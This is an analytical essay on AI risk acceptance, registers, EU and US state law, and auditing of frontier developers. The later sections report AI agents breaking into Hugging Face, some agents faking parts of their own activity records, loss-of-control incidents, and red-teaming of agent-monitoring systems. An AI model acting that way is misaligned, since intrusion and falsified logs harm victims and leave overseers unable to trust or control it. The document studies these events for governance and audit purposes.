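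To test this, he presented almost 500 people eligible for jury service with a scenario about a car accident. The versions differed in whether the company had analysed the risk before deciding against a safety improvement, and in what kind of analysis it had done. Jurors were no less likely to award punitive damages when a sound analysis had shown that the improvement cost more than it was worth. They awarded more when the company had put a higher value on a human life, as government agencies do. They seem to have used the company's figure as a starting point for the award.

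In the published abstract, Viscusi claims only that sound analysis failed to protect the company, but in the working paper's abstract he makes the stronger claim that analysis made punitive damages more frequent. Either result would give companies a reason not to write things down.

Viscusi's later work qualifies this a little. *Punitive Damages* again found that mock jurors punished companies for weighing risk against cost, but the size of the award depended on how the analysis was presented at trial. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made fewer such errors than jurors. The jurors' errors were especially large for accidents with a low probability and a large loss, which could make a catastrophic risk estimate harder to defend before a jury.

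The jurors may have had a point about Chrysler, however. If the latch went into a million vans (a figure invented for illustration), the change would have cost

$100,000 + 1,000,000 × $0.50 = $600,000,

which is well below the value that American regulators put on one life. Preventing a single death would have justified it. Chrysler's position was that the latch posed no significant risk, so the real dispute was about the estimate. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied to Viscusi that his finding was unsurprising after the scandal over the Ford Pinto, in which Ford had decided against an $11 safety change on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis. People may reasonably suspect that a company's own analysis favours the company.

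The legal danger is real but smaller than it appears from the headline awards. A judge cut the General Motors award to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court threw out the one against Chrysler. A developer that leaves an estimate out of the record still has the emails in which employees discuss the risk, and those may look worse. The legal argument matters even less in a catastrophe, because the damages would exceed everything the developer owned whether or not it had written an estimate.

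The greater danger is that fear of lawsuits makes the record useless. A signer who expects their words to be read out in court will write "low" instead of "0.8%", and won't mention the safeguard they turned down. One solution is to separate learning from blame. US law, for example, bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Collman and colleagues suggest that developers could at least discuss their estimates in closed sessions with auditors and regulators who can recognise a bad estimate and have the power to stop the work. The public would then have to trust those auditors and regulators, but the estimates would probably be more honest.

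### Who may accept a risk for the public

Even an accurate and useful record doesn't give the signer the right to endanger other people.

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Most passengers would refuse, but the driver does ask them first. Häggström compares this driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in August 2025 was about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the world's 8 billion people for permission. An AI model may bring far larger benefits than five saved minutes, but Häggström thinks even more restraint is needed because the possible loss is so large and no one can reliably estimate its probability.

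A company can sometimes let its customers decide how much safety is worth paying for. Viscusi gives the example of a buyer who pays extra for side airbags but not for a car built like a tank. He adds that this doesn't work for hazards such as pollution, which fall on people outside the sale, so the government has to regulate them. Catastrophic AI risk also falls on people outside the sale. An AI developer's customers can accept the risk that its model gives them bad advice, but they can't accept, on everyone else's behalf, the risk that it helps someone start a pandemic.

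A company's board is slightly better placed to accept the risk than its chief executive, because directors can be less involved in the launch and can overrule the people who want it. But directors owe their duties mainly to the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt to broaden the interests the board serves, although the public doesn't choose the trust's members either.

In other dangerous industries, a regulator usually decides how much risk is acceptable. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and finds that in all four, government agencies commonly set the limit and the company has to prove that it stays within it. Every company of the same type in a country follows the same rules, so none can gain an advantage by tolerating more risk than its competitors.

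The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the clearest case. Ziosi and colleagues note that the FAA, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. At that limit, any one such failure would occur on average about once a century in a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year.

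Regulators could justify this number because aviation had an accident record. Airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. Dividing that rate among about 100 possible catastrophic failures gives one per billion hours for each. This risk budget started from an accident rate the public already tolerated. An AI regulator would have no such rate to start from, so its limit would be much more of a political choice. This is an argument for letting a public body make that choice, but the body shouldn't claim to have calculated the answer.

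A regulator can also fail. The FAA delegated much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would depend even more on developers, who employ many of the experts and hold most of the evidence.

A country's regulator also doesn't represent people in other countries. Behrens and Özcan report that the acceptable frequency of reactor failure is 1 in 10,000 a year in the United States and 1 in 100,000 a year in France. Such differences are tolerable when most of the harm from an accident stays near the reactor. If an AI catastrophe could spread worldwide, the country with the loosest limit would be accepting the risk for everyone.

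Häggström argues that individual consent, which patients give before an operation, doesn't scale to projects that affect many people. Giving everyone a veto would let one person stop any such project, which would end most technological progress. Without vetoes, some people bear the risk without having agreed to it, and calling that informed consent is misleading. He concludes that developers need collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2025 he thought none of these conditions existed.

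An elected legislature could set a limit on catastrophic risk, or tell a regulator to set one. This is probably the closest practical equivalent to consent, since people can't vote on each new model, although voters in one country can't consent for those in another. The person signing for a developer would then only have to state that the risk is below the public limit and answer for that estimate, without claiming any right to choose the limit.

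Where there is no public limit on risk, a signature shows who made the decision but can't make the risk legitimate. It may even do harm by making an outrageous risk look routine. For people as pessimistic about superintelligent AI as Collman and colleagues, a chief executive's signature would be irrelevant. Supporters can answer that a signed 5% risk is easier to object to than an unstated one. This is true, but objecting only helps if somebody has the power to act on the objection, so a signing rule needs a limit above which no signature counts.

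Such a ceiling also has to cover more than one launch. Häggström discusses the "Faust parameter", a term that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined for the highest chance of human extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. Aaronson set his own at 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström's objection to using such a figure for each release is that the risks accumulate. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases, since

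0.98³⁵ ≈ 49%.

Aaronson meant his 2% to cover AI development as a whole. Developers release new models so often that together they would soon reach 35.

### The rival who would go ahead anyway

Developers can also argue that refusing to sign would achieve nothing, because a rival would run the same risk. That may be a reason to go ahead, but it isn't a reason to leave the decision unrecorded. A signer who relies on this argument can record it as the reason, name the rival, and predict when its model will appear and how dangerous it will be. Anyone with access to the record can later check whether the model appeared.

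The argument is also much stronger for some risks than for others. If criminals can already use a rival's model to write malicious software, a second model with the same abilities may add little risk, because most of them need only one. With loss of control, each additional model that might escape adds almost its full risk to the total, so going ahead is safer than refusing only if it makes the rival stop or become more careful. Anthropic's case for dropping its pause pledge depends on a similar guess about rivals.

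Comparisons with rivals also need a fixed baseline. Ziosi and colleagues mention a European transport principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one. AI developers use several baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. Since such baselines can rise with each release, a signer who uses one should also state the absolute risk, as Anthropic's policy already requires when that risk is significant.

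## What laws and codes require developers to record

The main rules on frontier AI are the European Union's code of practice and similar laws passed by California, New York and Illinois, and all of them let the developer choose its own limit on risk. A signed risk acceptance would mean more if a public body had set a limit that the signer had to respect. The rules affect risk acceptance mostly through what a developer has to write down and who gets to read it.

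The table covers five questions about each law or code. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share a column because their texts are substantially identical, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

| Question | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
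| Must the developer fix an acceptance criterion? | Yes, with a safety margin, but it chooses both | No, it only describes its thresholds for dangerous capabilities | No, as in California |
| Must it name a responsible person? | It must allocate four responsibilities, but nobody in particular has to accept the risk | No, it only describes its "internal governance practices" | Not directly, but an auditor assesses which senior staff it has put in charge |
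| Must it write down its reasons for going ahead? | Yes, with the conditions that would undermine them | No, it summarises its risk assessments and their results | No, as in California |
| Who sees the record? | The EU's AI Office sees the full report; the public may see a summary | The public sees the framework and summaries; the state receives summaries on internal use | The same, plus an outside auditor from 2028 |
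| Does any individual face a penalty? | No, the AI Act's fines fall on the company | No, the company pays, in California up to $1 million per violation | Apparently not; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

### The acceptance criterion in the EU Code

Only the EU Code requires a criterion for accepting risk. In Commitment 4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to set acceptance criteria, apply them to each model, and go ahead only if the model's "systemic risks" are acceptable. Systemic risk is the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, and it overlaps heavily with catastrophic risk.

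For each systemic risk, the developer defines a series of tiers. The tiers must be measurable and depend at least partly on what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why passing this test means the risks are acceptable.

Including the overall risk is an improvement on most developers' frameworks, but the Code gives no method for adding up the separate risks.

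Under the Code, a developer may use another criterion if tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Governance Framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this rule. OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release may be sound, but it doesn't seem to be a valid reason under the Code for omitting tiers.

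Developers also have to apply a safety margin, which should allow for errors in testing, for improvements to the model after the tests, and for safeguards that fail. Suppose a developer thinks models become dangerous at a score of 60% on a hacking benchmark. Users of its earlier models got about 8 points more out of them than its testers had, and it expects further training to add 5. It should then treat a model as dangerous from

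60 − 8 − 5 = 47%,

and from a lower score still if its safeguards are unreliable. (The figures are invented.) The Code requires an "appropriate" margin without giving a size, so another developer could subtract two points and claim to comply. It would at least have to tell the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, what margin it used.

The decision to proceed covers developing, selling and using the model, including the developer's own use. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must make them acceptable before proceeding. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict or recall the model.

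The Code has no procedure for an executive to sign for a risk that fails the criterion. In this respect it is stricter than the US military's rules, which let a senior enough official accept a High risk. But the developer wrote the criterion and can rewrite it. If it does, it has to record how and why it changed its framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. A reader of that record could see whether the developer had changed a threshold just before a model reached it.

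The timing is less satisfactory. The developer must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. Until then, it only has to run lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training. It has promised not to continue development unless the risks are acceptable, but for months it may have to judge those risks on fairly limited evidence.

### Four responsibilities, none of them acceptance

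Under the Code, developers also have to allocate four responsibilities for risk. The Code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

- **Oversight** of the whole process goes to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks goes to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- **Support and monitoring**, which includes assessing the risks, goes to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
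- **Assurance**, which means telling the board whether the process is adequate, goes to someone such as the head of internal audit.

This is close to what Campos and colleagues recommend, and it keeps the person who estimates a risk away from the launch schedule. Smaller companies can use a simpler version.

But the four responsibilities don't include accepting the risk. A signatory has to decide whether to proceed, but the Code doesn't specify who decides. It would allow the head of product to own a risk, receive the chief risk officer's estimate of it and then accept it. The Code treats a report as final once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require, which may or may not include a signature.

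### The model report

Measure 7.2 of the Code, "Reasons for proceeding", is the part most like a register's acceptance field. Before a model goes on the EU market, the developer must send the AI Office a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to proceed, including any influence from outsiders.

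The model report covers about four of the six parts of an explicit acceptance: the criterion, the reasons, the conditions and, through regular updates, the review date. It lacks the named authority, and it covers the stated risk less fully because a developer has to estimate probability and severity but can express the result as a word such as "moderate".

Other parts of the report would help a reader check the reasoning. The developer has to compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, which is roughly a comparison of residual and inherent risk. The report also has to include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are too few to estimate how often a model misbehaves, but they may be enough to show that a test was badly designed, and the AI Office can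 ask for more.

A developer that is short of time may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. It must still promptly send its reasons for proceeding. Requiring the reasons first is sensible, because reasons written three weeks after a launch are more likely to be a defence of it.

The Code doesn't require a risk register. Developers must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and be able to show them to the AI Office, but they can wait to compile them in one place until the AI Office asks. This saves companies some paperwork but makes the record much less useful than a register. Staff can't look up the current state of a risk in a file that nobody has compiled, and whoever compiles it later will already know how things turned out.

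Developers must keep technical documents, such as descriptions of tests and safeguards, for at least ten years after a model's release. It is less clear whether they must keep records of decisions to accept risk for the same period.

The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details.

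### The voluntary Code and the binding Act

Signing the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary. The Code offers developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act contains nothing as specific as the Code's acceptance criterion or its list of reasons for proceeding. A developer that doesn't sign the Code therefore has more freedom in how it complies, but it must persuade the AI Office that its method is good enough.

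The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require a company to restrict or recall them. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. A board would take a fine of that size seriously, but the executive who approved the model wouldn't have to pay it.

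Enforcement also depends on having people who can judge a model report. When the Code came out in July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They had assumed the chapter would cover 5 to 15 companies, which would allow roughly 7 to 20 staff per company. They also warned that the Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. If it covered 200, a unit of 100 staff would have one person for every two models.

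### What counts as catastrophic

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. In the Californian text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

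- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out some serious possibilities. Ten separate incidents that kill 40 people each wouldn't count, despite 400 deaths in total. The cyberattack in the coding assistant's invented register entry wouldn't count if it caused less than $1 billion in damage. The condition about human oversight matters even more. It might exclude the attack even at $5 billion, because criminals were directing the model.

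Under the EU's definition, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. There is no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The Code's list includes harmful manipulation, which the states' definition doesn't mention, and helping people carry out large cyberattacks. The EU's version is broader but vaguer, and two companies could reasonably disagree about whether it covers a given risk.

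A developer that sells in both places would do better to build its register from the broader list. A register based only on the states' definition might leave out the most likely way the coding assistant could cause a disaster.

### Frameworks with no minimum standard

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds and how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

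The law doesn't specify what the review has to find before the company can go ahead. Delaney and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company could write that its chief executive will consider the evidence and decide, and would comply if the chief executive did so.

When it releases a model, the company also publishes summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and outside evaluators' role in them. It doesn't have to explain why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

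Because the law requires companies to keep their own promises, it encourages them to write vague frameworks, unless customers, investors or other regulators press them to be specific. The state's attorney general can enforce a promise never to release a model with a residual risk above 1% a year much more easily than a promise to keep risks "acceptable".

Another provision gives a developer's lawyers one reason to want good records. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. An executive who put the risk at 0.8% could more easily show that the statement was reasonable if they had kept the evidence and reasoning behind the figure. There is still a danger that a jury will read the estimate in some other lawsuit.

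SB 53 also makes it harder for senior people to claim they never heard about a problem. Large developers must let staff who work on catastrophic risk report serious dangers anonymously, and must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The senior NASA officials who launched Challenger without learning of the engineers' objections had no such channel, but a quarterly report would have reached them too late, because the engineers objected the evening before the launch.

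The penalties are small relative to revenue. The maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company the law classes as large, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Only the attorney general can sue, as in New York and Illinois, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". An earlier version would have required annual independent audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the legislature removed this requirement.

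### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended RAISE Act. The annual audits start in 2028.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reporting, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The audit report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whom the company has made responsible for them and how much power those people have. Of the three states' requirements, this comes closest to identifying who is in charge.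 For example, an auditor could report that the head of safety has no power to delay a launch.

The rules on frameworks and audits don't require anyone at the developer to sign for the risk itself. The clearest personal signature they require is from the lead auditor, an outsider who signs the audit report to certify that the company followed its procedures. An auditor could truthfully certify that a company had complied with a framework that allowed far too much risk.

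The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. Even the larger fine is tiny for a company of the size the law covers.

In their 2025 versions, two California bills also dealt with outside checks: SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. In September 2026 several AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment but would not be fined. The board committee would, however, match the Code's preferred arrangement for oversight.

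### Reports on internal use

Delaney and colleagues propose a single standard for reports on the risks of internal use, designed to satisfy California, New York and the EU. They find that all three regimes require developers to make and carry out a plan for managing these risks, and to report on them, including the safeguards and the residual risk. They concede that the EU's position is less clear, because the AI Act doesn't specify whether internal use is in scope, although several parts of the Code suggest it is.

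California's reporting duty also requires less than their description suggests. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't mention residual risk or set a minimum for what the summary contains. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, which may make developers more candid but prevents outsiders from comparing the summaries.

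Developers send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set themselves. This can be too slow. Anthropic had an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, 42 days later. If a developer reports every 91 days and such a period begins at a random point between reports, the chance that a report falls due during it is

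42 / 91 ≈ 46%.

So more than half of such periods would pass without one. Delaney and colleagues propose tying reports to events instead. A developer would make a safety case when it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. If something later undermined that case, the regulator would get an update within 14 days. Developers would still report quarterly in case many small changes added up to a large one.

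Incidents are an obvious reason to reconsider a risk acceptance. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss is grounds for updating the model report. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents but not to reconsider the decisions that led to them. It also defines these incidents narrowly, since loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the attack would not have counted as loss of control. It might have qualified under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but that is far from certain. By contrast, the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, among the incidents developers should report, normally within five days.

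Delaney and colleagues organise the safety case around whether a model, or an employee who misuses it, has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. They expect that, as models improve, arguments based on a lack of means will weaken first. A developer that accepted a risk because its model couldn't hide its actions would therefore need to recheck that reason more often than most other reasons. They also want each report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion, which a regulator could use as a starting point for its review.

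Their test for acceptance is more doubtful. They think a developer should show that internal use doesn't pose meaningfully greater risk than AI systems already available to the public. This is easier to judge than absolute risk, and it focuses attention on what is new about the internal model. But like other comparisons with existing models, the test can get more lenient with every release. A developer that used it would still need a limit on absolute risk, and none of these laws sets one.

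## How registers and acceptance decisions are audited

Illinois will require outside audits of large AI developers from 2028, and outsiders have already examined parts of what Anthropic and OpenAI do. The value of an audit depends on what the auditor checks, which could be whether the risk register exists and is complete, whether the safeguards work as well as staff recorded, or whether it was reasonable to accept the remaining risk.

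For the invented entry on the coding assistant, an auditor checks the record by confirming that no field is empty and that the chief executive signed on 3 March. The auditor checks the safeguards by testing whether they stop about 80% of attacks. To check the acceptance, the auditor has to judge whether the company should have accepted a 0.8% yearly chance of $500 million in damage, given that the estimate ranged up to 1.6% and that the company may have turned down another safeguard.

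A complete record is weak evidence that the acceptance was reasonable, because a signed and dated form accepting an 8% risk of catastrophe would look just as complete. Checking records is by far the cheapest kind of audit, so companies will probably buy it unless somebody asks for a more thorough one.

### An audit step by step

The auditor starts by drawing a random sample from the full list of entries. Staff shouldn't choose the sample, because they would probably offer their best work. Suppose 10% of the entries are defective, for example because the risk owner has left the company. The chance that a sample misses all the defective entries is about

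0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

for 20 entries, and

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5%

for 40. The odds are somewhat better in a small register. If it has 50 entries and five are defective, a sample of 20 misses all five about 7% of the time.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every defect. An auditor who spots only half of them finds nothing in 36% of samples of 20 and 13% of samples of 40. Random sampling is also a poor way to find a single terrible entry, since a sample of 20 from a register of 50 misses any given entry 60% of the time. It makes sense to check every entry that could involve mass deaths and sample only the rest.

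Next, the auditor calls each owner in the sample without warning. The owner should be able to name the risk, describe the safeguards and explain what happens if an indicator crosses its threshold. Each call takes about ten minutes and exposes owners who didn't know they were listed in the register.

The auditor then tests the safeguards. The coding assistant's safeguards must stop at least 75% of attacks, and its register entry lists a rate of 80%. If they stop 80 out of 100 test attacks, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the true rate could still be below 75%. If they stop 80% of 400 attacks, the margin shrinks to about 4 points, which keeps the range just above 75%. Each attack has to be realistic from start to finish, so running 400 could be expensive.

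A test that takes less work is to look for any way past a safeguard. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists two such exercises in 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, and later a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. This kind of test can show that a safeguard fails, but not how often.

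After that, the auditor traces the acceptance to a dated decision. Anyone can type a date on a form, so the auditor also checks the computer's edit log, which should show that the signer signed before the launch and saw the same estimate that is on the form. The auditor then checks that the signer had the authority to accept the risk and that the conditions of the acceptance have held since.

Finally, the auditor looks for criteria that changed shortly before a release. The auditor compares every version of the thresholds, tolerances and estimates from the previous few months, and asks who made each change and on what evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report.

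Anthropic's revised research threshold took effect on 8 July, and its risk report covers models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor should apply the research threshold's old wording to the same models and see whether the conclusion changes, though none of this shows that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid crossing a threshold.

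### From incidents back to the register

All these steps start from entries in the register, so they can't reveal a risk that nobody entered. To find one, the auditor has to start from the company's incident log. For each incident or near miss, the auditor looks for the entry that should have covered it, using the register as it stood the day before, because a later version may well have a new entry. The auditor records a gap if there was no entry, and otherwise can compare the entry's estimate with what happened.

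California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That number is an allegation, but it suggests how many incidents in OpenAI's log an auditor might have to trace. If an auditor traced 80 incidents and found no risk register entry for 20 of them, a quarter of the incidents would have come from risks that nobody had recorded.

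METR wants AI companies to systematically log incidents like the one involving Hugging Face and look for the root causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, METR says, independent researchers would conduct these investigations or at least review them.

This method finds only risks that have already caused some trouble. An engineered pandemic may have no near misses before it happens. The method also depends on accurate logs, which can no longer be assumed when an incident involves AI agents. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents worked out how to fake parts of their own activity records. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

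### Internal audit and the three lines

A company's own staff can do most of these checks, usually under the Institute of Internal Auditors' "three lines" model. The first line is the people who do the work and own its risks. The second is specialists who monitor the risks and challenge the owners. The third is internal auditors, who check both groups and report to the board. At the coding assistant's developer, the first line would be the head of product and the filter's engineer, the second would be the chief risk officer, and the third would be an internal audit team. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied the model to AI developers.

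Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that these companies need internal auditors because dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected, their risks are inherently hard to assess, and it is difficult to stop a model from causing harm after release. He adds that developers don't seem to follow best practice in risk governance. Since the specialists who assess risks may miss some, someone should check their methods. SaferAI's study found that few developers had promised such checks by late 2025.

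Schuett also warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it achieves little if the auditors can't recognise an ineffective practice.

Capture is a particular problem for risk acceptance because at OpenAI and Anthropic the chief executive makes or shares in the decision. An internal auditor who thinks an acceptance was unreasonable has to criticize the head of the company. Reporting to the board helps only if the board also sets the auditor's pay and decides whether to dismiss them.

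A career financial auditor can check when someone signed a risk acceptance, but probably lacks the skills to judge a test for jailbreaks. A company can hire outside specialists, who are also more independent, but then more people learn its secrets. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses this trade-off and how often to audit without slowing the company down too much.

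### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits that go well beyond testing models. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also cover internal use of models and how the company makes safety decisions. For this, auditors would need governance records and interviews with staff, the same access that an audit of risk acceptance requires.

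The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

- At **AAL-1**, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
- At **AAL-2**, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and assess the company's risks as a whole.
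- At **AAL-3**, they take still less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes.
- At **AAL-4**, they can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. So for now, an auditor can't rule out that a determined developer keeps a second register in which it records risks more candidly.

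They also want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an assumption fails, because a conclusion can become misleading within days. A risk acceptance should lapse in the same way, so both could use the same list of conditions. For example, if a developer connects its model to a new payment system, the chief executive may need to sign the acceptance again and the auditor may need to issue a new opinion on it.

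The plan needs many more auditors than exist, and Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. They propose accreditation and an "auditor of auditors", similar to the body that oversees American accounting firms. The auditor register that California legislators once proposed would have been a modest start. Several of the paper's contributors know the work well because they work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, but their employers would gain from more demand for it.

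### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are probably the closest thing to an acceptance decision that outsiders have examined repeatedly. METR published five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for two of its Claude models. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and also shared an unredacted report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

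The next review was much more critical. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. A check of the paperwork could not have shown that the developer's reasoning about residual risk was insufficient. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. But the review came out in May, about three months after the report, so it improved the explanation of a decision Anthropic had already made.

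Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They used only the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but the power to veto still weakens a series of reviews, because readers can't tell whether the company blocked others.

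METR had far more access for its November review of the section on automated research. It did the review alongside a wider study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own work, which took 11 weeks according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

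Readers can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

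Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the blogger thezvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He thought the Trust should request one next time.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much the length of a visit matters. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe three visits to OpenAI's offices totaling six days, instead of the planned two.

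On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. The investigators then substantially revised their report. OpenAI deserves credit for giving them more access, but if it had kept to the original two days, the public would have read conclusions based on a much smaller sample that OpenAI had picked.

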